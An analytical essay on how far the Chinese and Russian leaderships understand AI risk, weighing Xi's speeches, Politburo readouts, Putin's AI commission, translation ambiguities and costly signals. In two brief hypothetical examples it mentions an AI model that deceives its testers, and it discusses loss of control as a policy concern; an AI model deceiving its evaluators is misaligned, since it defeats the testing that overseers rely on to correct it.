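# Whether the Chinese and Russian leaderships understand AI risk, and what they want from AI

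## What counts as AI risk, and how outsiders read Beijing and Moscow

The governments of China and Russia both treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority, and both have told officials to guard against its dangers. In each country, a small circle around one leader, Xi Jinping in China and Vladimir Putin in Russia, makes the main decisions in private. Outsiders therefore have to infer how those leaders understand the dangers, and what they want from AI, from speeches, official summaries of closed meetings, laws, appointments and spending. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China announced a government dialogue on AI, and what American negotiators can usefully raise in those talks depends partly on which dangers the Chinese side already believes in.

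### The dangers a leader may have in mind

"AI risk" can refer to at least seven things. Criminals, terrorists or an enemy state may misuse a system that works as intended, for instance to plan a biological attack. A system may fail by accident, as when a medical program misreads a scan. In a loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese), AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. AI may put many people out of work. It may spread facts and opinions that weaken the government's hold on power, which Chinese officials treat as a matter of "political security", meaning the security of Communist Party rule. A country may come to depend on foreign chips or models that a rival can withhold or tamper with. And military AI may turn a crisis into a war that neither side chose, because machines act faster than commanders can think or because one side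 misreads the other's systems.

Leaders can take AI risk seriously and still favor conflicting remedies, depending on which risk worries them most. A leader who worries most about dependence on foreign technology has a reason to build faster, while one who worries most about loss of control has a reason to hold back the most capable systems.

In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a detailed inventory of AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty. These include political content, a long-standing concern of the Party, as well as job losses, help for makers of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the abuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The framework is not binding. Sheehan and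 Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think its main audience is domestic, despite its official English translation, because the regulator released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week and because, within four months of the first version, the standards body that issued it had drafted a plan for technical standards to carry it out.

The Russian wording is less detailed. Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026 and ordered it to analyse "key risks and threats" and coordinate measures to "neutralize" them, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). The mandate, as Meduza reported it, does not specify the threats.

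### Naming a danger, explaining it, paying to prevent it

We can distinguish three degrees of understanding. A government may name a danger. It may explain what kind of system would cause the danger, through what failure and by what steps. Or it may spend money, accept delay or give up an advantage to prevent it.

The Russian mandate mentions "threats" without elaborating, while the Chinese framework gives more detail on some subjects than on others. On weapons, the framework explains that models absorb knowledge with military uses during training, and that extremists could get such knowledge through systems that look up documents before answering. It therefore proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data. On open-weight models, it proposes only that assessment of security flaws "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. On loss of control, it calls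 for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures offer some protection, but an off-switch might not work in a real loss of control.

Specialists from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to Framework 2.0, so its explanations are evidence of what those specialists understand. The Politburo may or may not have absorbed their reasoning. A leader who refuses to give anything up to reduce a danger can still understand it, and judge that falling behind a rival would be worse. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice.

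### Who decides in Beijing

In China the Communist Party outranks the government. The Politburo, some twenty leaders under Xi as general secretary, is at the top of the Party and has a smaller Standing Committee within it. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) explains that the Politburo meets roughly monthly to discuss proposals and check progress. The Politburo also occasionally holds a "collective study session" with an expert on a single subject.

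Lower-level agencies write the rules. Sheehan maps them in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars and that parts of his map are informed speculation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead author and enforcer of the binding AI rules. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. For most of the past five years it tested models for "content security", the political risk in what they might produce. In the last two years it has also looked at cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

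After ChatGPT's debut, the leadership gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy, but never announced it. Sheehan cannot say how well the coordination works. The science ministry focuses on the long term, and since 2023 it has served as the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang of the Standing Committee. The industry ministry handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the rules. The signatures on a document give some idea of which agencies had influence over it. For example, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued the May 2026 rules on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes.

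The armed forces answer to a separate body, the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs and which appears in public less often. An officer from its Joint Staff Department lectured the Politburo on border, coastal and air defence in July 2024, and according to CSIS, a Washington research institute, the study session of 30 July 2026 dealt with modernising the armed forces. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a CAC rule on chatbots about what Chinese generals fear or intend.

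Sheehan adds that conversations are hard to rely on because the Chinese officials best placed to talk with Americans often hold little power, while more powerful officials often have little experience or interest in such talks.

### Who decides in Moscow

Putin makes the final decisions in Russia, and his presidential administration prepares them. The commission he created by decree on 26 February 2026 brings the main players together. Its first co-chairs were Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of that administration, and Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister. They, not Putin, chaired its second meeting on 15 July, according to the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026). A government subcommittee sits below the commission, and KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* describes it as part of a three-tier system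 that extends to the regions.

RBC's *Путин создал комиссию по вопросам развития технологий ИИ* lists the members of Putin's commission on AI development, who include the defence minister, the director of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Sberbank head German Gref, and the digital minister, whose ministry handles much of the everyday regulation. The list does not include the secretary of the Security Council, where Putin meets his military and intelligence chiefs. The defence minister and the FSB director belong to both bodies, however, which gives the Council a link to the commission.

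Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that builds and sells AI models, sits on Putin's commission on AI development, which is responsible for identifying AI's dangers. At the bank's conference in November 2025, Putin called for a headquarters to direct the AI industry, as Kommersant's *Путин создал комиссию по вопросам развития ИИ* recalls. HSE University in Moscow studied AI's future with the bank, and the results were to inform the government's research programme. Sberbank also employs the commission's former co-chair, Grigorenko. He lost his government post on 22 October 2026 and became a deputy chairman of the bank's management board in November, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин включил Дмитрия Чернышенко в комиссию по развитию ИИ*. On 26 November Putin replaced him as co-chair with another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию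 по вопросам ИИ* (2026) reported. Warnings about AI can still be raised, but these ties give a strong voice to a company with a reason to discount them.

### What each kind of document can show

A readout is an official summary of a closed meeting, and for China the readouts of study sessions matter most. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, describes how the Party prepares these two-hour sessions. Functionaries pick a lecturer whose views suit the leader and work through the text with him, holding up to three dress rehearsals. One professor spent over three months on his lecture. The public sees only a condensed version of Xi's closing remarks. The sessions mostly publicize a view the leader already holds, but action sometimes follows. A session on military governance in July 2023 preceded a purge in which nine generals lost their posts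 that December.

Scholars have long disagreed about how much the Politburo's collective study sessions reveal. The briefing *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* treats them as "valuable clues" to what the leaders are focused on. Saunders (2007), in *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, added that they may show what leaders want the public to believe they are focused on. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021) was harsher about Xi's sessions, judging them to be more "policy signalling or political charade" than learning.

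The Politburo's choice of subjects for its study sessions is probably the safest evidence for outsiders to interpret. People's Daily Online's official list, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, shows one session on AI between October 2022 and April 2026, held on 25 April 2025, though a session on "future industries" followed in January 2026. An earlier Politburo had studied AI in October 2018, and UDN's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* calls it the only frontier technology to come up twice. The official list skips from the twelfth session to the fourteenth without explanation, so even the record of subjects has a gap.

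Official wording is harder to interpret. In the April 2025 readout, Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented", and specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* drew different lessons from it. Scott Singer saw it as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of safety concerns to date. Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since earlier statements and by the lack of any mention of large language models or human-level AI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou pointed out that Xi had given no concrete risk scenario. On this evidence, the readout shows that Xi stressed AI's risks, but not which risks he meant.

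Many readouts are less informative. When Ding Xuexiang met a Beijing business school's advisory board, chaired by Tim Cook, in October 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported that he stressed the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI. The summary shows that a top leader raised AI governance with foreign executives, but it mentions no dangers.

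Speeches carry more of the speaker's own emphasis, but how far to trust them depends partly on the audience. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that remarks scientists make in Chinese to a Chinese audience, and don't promote abroad, are hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners, because they mainly affect opinion at home. The same test works for politicians up to a point, but a leader can also perform for his own citizens.

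A decree has legal force. Putin's October 2019 decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (Kremlin, 2019, translated by CSET), ordered annual progress reports to the president and funding for AI in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. Such a text shows what the president wanted and who is responsible for it, but not whether anyone delivered. Checking that requires the budget, which records what a government chose to fund over other things. But both states keep much military spending secret, and a budget line for AI "security" may fund protection against accidents, hackers or dissent.

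### Words that cover too much

That last ambiguity starts with the languages themselves. The Chinese *anquan* means both safety (against accidents) and security (against enemies). When Xi asked in 2018 for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and *kekong*, DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) used "secure, reliable, and controllable"; others write "safe" instead of "secure". The choice can determine whether an English reader thinks of preventing accidents or of policing. A Chinese think tank's white paper, in DigiChina's *Translation*, lists monitoring public opinion among the uses of AI that "ensure national security".

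*Kekong*, "controllable", is even more ambiguous. On its own, it can mean under human control, under Party authority, secure against attack, or free of foreign technology. DigiChina's editor thinks the compound *zizhu kekong*, which Xi used when discussing chips and software, clearly means having no troublesome dependence on foreigners. An essay on technology and national security used the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", which the newsletter AI Safety in China took to suggest concern about loss of control. That may be right, but an official worried about American chips could have used the same slogan.

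The Russian word *bezopasnost* can likewise mean safety or security. It appears in the phrase for workplace safety rules and in the names of the Security Council and the FSB. RBC reports that the new commission's tasks include the use of AI for defence and the country's *bezopasnost*, where the word clearly has its military sense. In a phrase like "the *bezopasnost* of AI", readers can tell which meaning is intended only from the surrounding text.

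### Weighing a sentence against an act

Official statements are easy to make and often ambiguous, so analysts look for costly signals, which are acts a government would be unlikely to take unless it held the belief they suggest. The idea comes from the study of bargaining between states, where each side has reasons to mislead the other. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defines these signals by what the sender would lose by backing down, and sorts them into four mechanisms. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment. It can incur sunk costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities or a registration system for algorithms. It can accept instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of how it uses its chips. Or it can take on reducible costs, which it bears up front but can later recover, such as investment in models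 whose workings people can interpret.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Of 200 leaderships, 100 fear loss of control, so an analyst who knows nothing else about one of them starts at 50%. At a summit, each can sign a sentence about keeping AI under human control. Ninety of the fearful leaderships sign, and so do 75 of the others, because signing requires little of them and pleases the hosts. Since 90 of the 165 signatories have the fear, a signature raises the analyst's estimate only to about 55%. If the analyst instead sees a government halt a leading laboratory's release, which 30 of the fearful leaderships would do but only five of the others, the estimate rises from 50% to 30 out of 35, or about 86%.

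| What the analyst sees (all numbers invented) | Likely if the leadership fears loss of control | Likely if it does not | 50% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a summit sentence | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Halts a leading laboratory's release | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Halts it, where censorship is also a plausible motive | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Does not halt it | 70% | 95% | 42% |

Ten summit statements about AI risk would be as strong evidence of a leadership's concern as one halted AI release only if each statement were independent, and officials copy approved phrases from one text to the next. The absence of a halt is also weak evidence that a leadership is unconcerned, because most leaderships would not order one however worried they were.

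How strongly an action suggests that a leadership fears losing control of AI depends mainly on the third column, the chance that a leadership without that fear would have done the same. China's compulsory registration and testing of models is costly in CSET's sense. But the CAC set it up mainly to police political content, as Sheehan explains, so a government that had never considered loss of control would still have had enough reason to build it.

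## The case that China's leaders take loss of control seriously

Xi Jinping's public language about AI has become more alarmed and more specific since 2018. In October of that year he asked officials to look into AI's "potential" risks. In July 2026, at an international conference in Shanghai, he called for better measures against *shikong*, loss of control. People who think he means it point to this record and to the scientists he has chosen to hear from. They can also argue that the Communist Party, which has spent decades making sure nobody else can take power in China, has a selfish reason to fear machines that nobody can stop.

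### What Xi has said since 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. According to the official readout, Xi told officials to study and prevent the technology's potential risks but gave no examples. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor presumes the session was meant to clarify how officials should carry out the national AI plan, which the government had published the year before.

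In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted a long decision on reform that included a call for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The clause appears in a passage on public safety, close to food, medicines and biosecurity, which suggests that it concerns accidents and disasters more than censorship. But it is only one clause, with no indication of what the system should supervise. Nine months later, a ChinaTalk contributor saw little result from it besides the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that seemed to exist mostly to talk to foreigners.

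Xi was more forceful at the second AI session, on 25 April 2025. He called the risks "unprecedented" and wanted China to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). These systems suggest a concern with more than what chatbots say, because governments set up early warning and emergency response for dangers such as floods and epidemics, which arrive suddenly and spread before officials understand what is happening. But the same systems would also suit a large cyberattack or a panic on social media, and most of the readout concerns chips, software, data and industrial uses.

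Loss of control first appears in a speech on "future industries" that Xi Jinping gave to the Politburo on 30 January 2026. In the readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi asks officials to "guard against related risks" but names none. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech four months later, on 1 June (Li 2026, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*). In the full Chinese text, Xi repeats the three systems from April 2025 and asks officials to prepare for new types of risk. He lists loss of control of technology (*jishu shikong*) first, ahead of ethical lapses and the misuse of data.

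The speech covered more than AI. *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026) lists as priorities quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. An engineered microbe that escaped from a factory would also count as technology out of control. Party editors may also have revised the text before printing it. Even so, the difference between the two versions supports the case that Xi is worried, because it shows how much a readout can leave out. Helen Toner noticed that the April 2025 readout did not mention human-level AI, but this is weaker evidence than it looked, since nobody outside the Party has seen the full speech from that session.

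That summer, an English summary of a speech by Xi also left out a warning about AI, though the omission was smaller. Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing on 8 July 2026. In the full text, printed by Hubei Daily (2026), he calls AI and other frontier technologies a "double-edged sword" and says this is increasingly visible. He asks for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and again for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua's English summary, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits the double-edged sword, and its passage on risk refers only to science and technology in general.

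Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). His speech, which the government published in full in Chinese and English, is the best single piece of evidence for the view. Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*). He asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and keep it "always under human control". Near the end he added that they should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

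Xi named both inherent risks (*neisheng*), which arise inside a system, and secondary ones (*yansheng*), which follow from its effects. A model that learned to deceive its testers would be an inherent risk, and mass unemployment a secondary one. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin suggests that the distinction may indicate that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. She also thinks the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

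The official English version leaves out the other detail. In the Chinese text, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. Scientists who worry about loss of control similarly argue that safeguards which work for today's systems may fail for more capable ones, so safety work has to keep pace with progress. Xi did not need the comparison if he only wanted to sound concerned, although "the more, the more" is also a common flourish in Chinese speeches.

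Xi opened with questions for the whole world, and translation blurs these as well. In the official English, the first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" and the second is about ensuring "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a separate English version, is closer to the Chinese in the first question, with machines that "begin to think", and translates *anquan* in the second as "safety".

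Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses that day, along with cooperation centres with six regional groupings and help for 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system. None of his practical offers dealt with loss of control. In the passage where he appealed for human control, he also objected to stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

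Xi repeated the phrase about human control at the White House on 24 September, saying that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Politeness explains little of this, because his host opposed guardrails and had posted earlier that day that he wanted AI kept "exactly where it is". Reputation explains more, because Xi could, without giving anything up, look like the responsible one next to a president who rejects limits.

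When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for joint work against AI's "safety risks" and repeated that AI must remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as writing "security risks", presumably because the Chinese word was again *anquan*. Trump again disagreed. He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

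### How far the statements go

The table compares each statement with the three degrees of understanding: naming a danger, explaining it, and giving something up to prevent it. It also shows how early in his remarks Xi raised the subject, a rough measure of its prominence.

| Date and audience | Where the passage on risk comes | Degree reached |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018, Politburo (readout) | Near the end | Names risk in general |
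| April 2025, Politburo (readout) | Second-to-last paragraph | Names risk in general, with types of safeguard |
| 30 January 2026, Politburo (full text) | Last of five points | Names loss of control, for new technologies as a group |
| 8 July 2026, Chinese scientists and officials (full text) | Last of six points | Names risk from AI, with types of safeguard |
| 17 July 2026, World AI Conference (full text) | Second of four points, and again at the close | Names loss of control of AI and begins to explain it |
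| September and November 2026, Trump (press reports) | A sentence each time | Names the need for human control |

Xi has clearly reached the first degree. In Shanghai he came close to the second by tying the danger to the speed of progress and saying that some risks are inherent. He has never described in public what kind of system might escape human control, why it would resist correction, or what would happen next. None of these statements commits China to spend a particular sum, delay a model or give up an advantage.

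Safety's gain in prominence is narrower than it first seems, because Xi moved the subject up only when he had a large foreign audience, in Shanghai. Speaking to Chinese scientists on 8 July, he treated it more fully than before but still put it last of six subjects. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or fold it into a catch-all sentence. She reads its place in the Shanghai speech, together with the fuller treatment on 8 July, as "a subtle but meaningful posture shift".

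For that reason, the January speech may be better evidence of what Xi believes than the July one, even though it is vaguer about AI. He was speaking privately to the Politburo, and the officials who wrote the public summary left the phrase out, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to impress foreigners. The later statements add less evidence than their number suggests, because those from July, September and November repeat "always under human control" in almost the same words. The repetition does show that this wording passed whatever review such statements go through, and that Xi was willing to use it with Trump twice.

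### How the worry could have reached the top

Xi trained as a chemical engineer and did not get the idea of loss of control from reading machine-learning papers, so someone must have brought it to him or his speechwriters. It most likely reached them through a small number of senior scientists, and some of that route is on the public record.

Both of the professors who have lectured the Politburo on AI have written or spoken about its dangers. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the 2018 lecture and later co-wrote a paper on technical countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across nearly all mental work. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the 2025 lecture. He has called AI a double-edged sword and pointed out that people have used technology to hold societies back and even to "cause disasters for humanity".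 A ChinaTalk contributor concludes that Xi's chosen experts are more like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneers who warn of catastrophe, than like Yann LeCun, who dismisses such warnings.

That is suggestive, but the lectures themselves are secret. Gao's paper appeared in 2021, three years after he spoke to the Politburo, so it cannot show what he told them. He is also better known as director of a laboratory in Shenzhen with military links. Zheng works on computer vision and robotics, which are central to Beijing's industrial plans, and he has long argued for pursuing basic research and practical applications together. Party officials could have picked him for any of these reasons. Xi used the same phrase as Zheng, "double-edged sword", in July 2026, but it is a cliché in both Chinese and English.

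Since the Party picks lecturers to suit the leader's views, Zheng probably did not change Xi's mind in April 2025. If Zheng was chosen partly for his views on risk, then Xi or his staff had taken an interest months earlier, which would strengthen the case because their worry would predate the session. Nobody outside the process knows whether his views on risk played a part.

Experts' concerns may also have reached the leadership through Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who has lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Xi's request for early warning and emergency response resembles both Xue's subject and documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association distributed at the AI summit in Paris in early 2025. One of the association's more ambitious aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that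 might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk's contributor thinks the ideas of Xue and other worried experts are "clearly" finding an audience at the top of the Party, which overstates the evidence. The wording is similar and the timing fits, but no available record shows the idea passing from one text to the other, and officials may have taken the language from ordinary disaster planning.

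Andrew Yao is the most eminent of the scientists involved. A winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, he is a leading Chinese participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements about the most serious risks. Xi has written him a personal letter of high praise. The letter shows that Yao has Xi's respect, which would help if he wanted to raise an alarm. But Yao has also trained many of China's best computer scientists, and Xi could have praised him for that alone.

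The phrase "public good" may show how an idea can change on its way to China's leaders. Xue was lead author of a report that described AI *safety* as a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits when anyone reduces the danger. A group including Xue used the same language in a statement from the Dialogues' meeting in Venice. In April 2025, Xi called AI an "international public good". ChinaTalk's contributor finds it plausible that Xi or his drafters took the expression from the scientists, but points out that its meaning had changed. The scientists were talking about averting AI's dangers, while Xi was talking about sharing its benefits, above all with poorer countries. "International" is also a weaker word than "global" in Chinese, because it describes dealings between states rather than the interests of the world as a whole. If the phrase did come from the scientists, it had lost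 its reference to danger by the time Xi used it, and the same could have happened to other warnings.

In July 2023, Elon Musk described his recent meetings with senior Chinese officials in a live audio discussion with two members of the US Congress. He said he had told the officials that a superintelligence built in China could end up running the country in place of the Communist Party, and he thought the argument had made an impression. The argument presents loss of control as a threat to the Party's own power, which would explain why leaders with little interest in foreign philosophy might still care. But the story is hearsay, and Musk's account of these private conversations flatters him. He also said after the trip that China would be starting to regulate AI, although its internet regulator had already published draft rules for generative AI that April, before he arrived. His account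 is best treated as a plausible description of how the argument might appeal to officials, not as evidence that it influenced Xi.

### What persuades the analysts

Specialists commonly hold that concern about loss of control has grown among Chinese experts and officials and has now reached the top in some form, but few claim that Xi fears it the way Bengio does. Matt Sheehan argued as early as 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly, relying mainly on the scientists' warnings and the Third Plenum's clause. By 2025 he and Scott Singer could also cite the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, draws on a broader collection of research papers, expert statements, standards and speeches. This collection is good evidence that many people in the Chinese system now take the subject seriously,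 but weaker evidence about Xi, who may hear only a small part of what they say.

Other analysts draw slightly stronger conclusions from the 2026 speeches. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concludes in DigiChina's forum that attention to AI regulation and ethics within the government has risen substantially. She expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati is more cautious. She thinks the mention of loss of control refers to AI systems "running afoul", but does not think the speech establishes that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. She suspects, based on an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, that the Party has a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and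 power as machines take over more decisions.

Lu offers the best explanation of the change's timing. While Chinese models lagged behind American ones, she argues, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate only how companies applied them. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, it is becoming China's own problem. The dates fit her explanation, since the April 2025 session came a few months after the company DeepSeek surprised the world with its models, and Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 to coincide with the Shanghai conference. If she is right, officials' worry should grow as Chinese models improve, whether or not the scientists keep their access.

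But a stronger AI industry also gives Beijing more reason to *look* worried, as Lu herself says, because foreign customers and governments want reassurance from a country whose models they may come to depend on. Beijing would therefore make the same speeches whether it was afraid or only concerned for its reputation. Its decisions about open-weight models might be better evidence. A leadership that feared losing control of AI would have particular reason to hesitate before publishing the most capable models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Arcesati notes press reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its companies' models, but she cannot tell whether the motive is fear of what the models might do or a wish to keep know-how from leaking abroad. But in Shanghai, just before he turned to risk, Xi urged the world to seize a "rare, historic opportunity"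 and encourage open source.

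## The case that AI safety in Beijing mainly means the Party's security

Other analysts agree that Xi worries about AI but doubt that his main worry is machines escaping human control. They think that when Chinese leaders ask for AI that is *anquan*, they have political security in mind first, and then foreign spies, hackers and American technological power. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University made an early version of this argument in Arcesati and Creemers's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, concluding from Chinese policy texts that managing risk was a first priority, particularly where "regime integrity" was at stake. These analysts see loss of control as a late addition to Beijing's concerns, perhaps made partly for foreign audiences.

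### AI on a list of security tasks

The Party's National Security Commission discussed AI on 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Xi launched the commission in 2013 to coordinate security work within the Party, as the political scientist Sheena Greitens explains in China Leadership Monitor. At its first meeting, in April 2014, he called political security the "root" of national security, according to a Tsinghua University collection of his remarks (2023).

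The official English readout of the 2023 meeting, on gov.cn, lists five tasks for officials: maintain political security, improve the "security governance" of network data and AI, build a monitoring and early-warning system for national security risks, promote the rule of law in security work, and strengthen education on the subject. The Chinese readout uses the same word, *anquan*, for the Party's hold on power and, a few characters later, for what officials should achieve in AI.

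In April 2025, Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI. The commission had already adopted guidelines on monitoring and early warning for national security risks in general in 2023, so Xi's drafters may simply have applied the security apparatus's usual measures to a new subject.

Still, a list is weak evidence. Officials gave AI a separate item instead of placing it under political security, and Xi's idea of national security also covers the economy, the armed forces, culture and society. The readout mentions AI once and describes no danger. On the same day, scientists and executives including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Taipei Times reported the two events together, but nothing in the readout suggests that the commission discussed extinction.

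### The dangers that worry the state security minister

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned on 13 September 2026 that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security", according to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. His article appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration of China manages.

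He put "public-opinion wars" by "hostile forces" at the top of his list. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) describes how a fake video of Xi saying something he never said could spread instantly and cause unrest. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese documents, writes in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that AI can produce persuasive, varied and apparently human text cheaply enough for an enemy to use it on an industrial scale. The variety makes censorship harder, because a thousand different rumours are far harder to delete than a thousand copies of one.

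Chen also warned of AI that finds flaws in computer systems and writes malware to exploit them, and of foreign intelligence agencies using AI to collect Chinese secrets. All the dangers these reports describe involve a hostile person or government using AI successfully, and none involves a system that turns against the people who run it.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concludes that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries, not as a humanitarian matter (Dima, 2026, *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reads the article as reflecting a broader view that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find vulnerabilities and defend against new kinds of attackers. An official with those fears has a reason to want more capable Chinese models soon.

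Chen emphasizes spies partly because catching them is his job as a minister, so his article is better evidence of what the security services fear than of how Xi ranks the dangers. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), a report on the article in China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, opened with his call for a comprehensive system to prevent AI risks and keep the technology's development "healthy and orderly". Someone who read only that opening might think Chen shared the scientists' worries.

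### Human control as the protection of human judgment

Rebecca Arcesati has a narrower objection to reading the Shanghai speech as a sign of concern about alignment. She accepts that Xi raised loss of control, but doubts that this shows such concern. In DigiChina's forum, she contrasts the Party's broad idea of human control with debates abroad, especially in the West, which focus on superintelligence and the existential threat it could pose.

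She bases this contrast on a theory-journal essay whose title she does not give. The journal, subject and approximate date fit *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, which *Qiushi* published on 15 July under the pen name Wen Ping.

Wen Ping asks whether people will give up independent judgment and submit to an algorithm's output, and whether workers will end up as appendages who label data for machines. Wen Ping sees a "deeper danger" when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works. The essay attacks the belief that algorithms can and should run business, society and institutions, which Wen Ping traces to Western thinking that values efficiency above all. Wen Ping counters this belief by citing Marx, for whom machines extend human abilities and should not come to dominate people.

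In Wen Ping's account, people hand their decisions to a machine because it is efficient and could take them back if they noticed what they had lost, whereas in a loss of control they would try to take them back and fail. Wen Ping's remedies include laws, ethics reviews, liability for companies, and teaching the public how algorithms work. Public education might well help people who trust a recommendation system too much, but it would do nothing about a model that deceives its testers.

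The essay also weakens one piece of evidence that Xi fears runaway AI. Two days before Xi tied measures against loss of control to the speed of AI's progress, Wen Ping wrote that the more powerful the technology, the more promptly institutional norms must keep pace. This was probably a stock formula that Party writers could apply to whatever danger they were discussing, though it was Xi's text that applied it to loss of control.

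Wen Ping's essay supports Arcesati's doubt better than it supports the claim that safety means the Party's security. It never mentions political security or the Party's leadership, and it focuses on the judgment and dignity of people in general. However, it assigns duties to companies, platforms and developers but none to a government that uses algorithms to hand out opportunities. The essay also does not carry much authority. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, lists it among the closing columns of an issue that was mostly about the Party's 105th anniversary.

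### Catching up and looking responsible

Xiaomeng Lu's explanation is that attention to safety rose as Chinese models neared the frontier. This could be true even if Beijing's leaders do not share the scientists' fears. She adds in DigiChina's forum that a government seeking credibility as a global leader has to engage with other countries' concerns.

Lu cites the Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state urged the United Nations in 2025 to set binding limits on AI development. Chinese leaders gain by showing such people that they understand the problem, particularly in countries whose choice of AI models could affect the competition with American companies. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. She also points out that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

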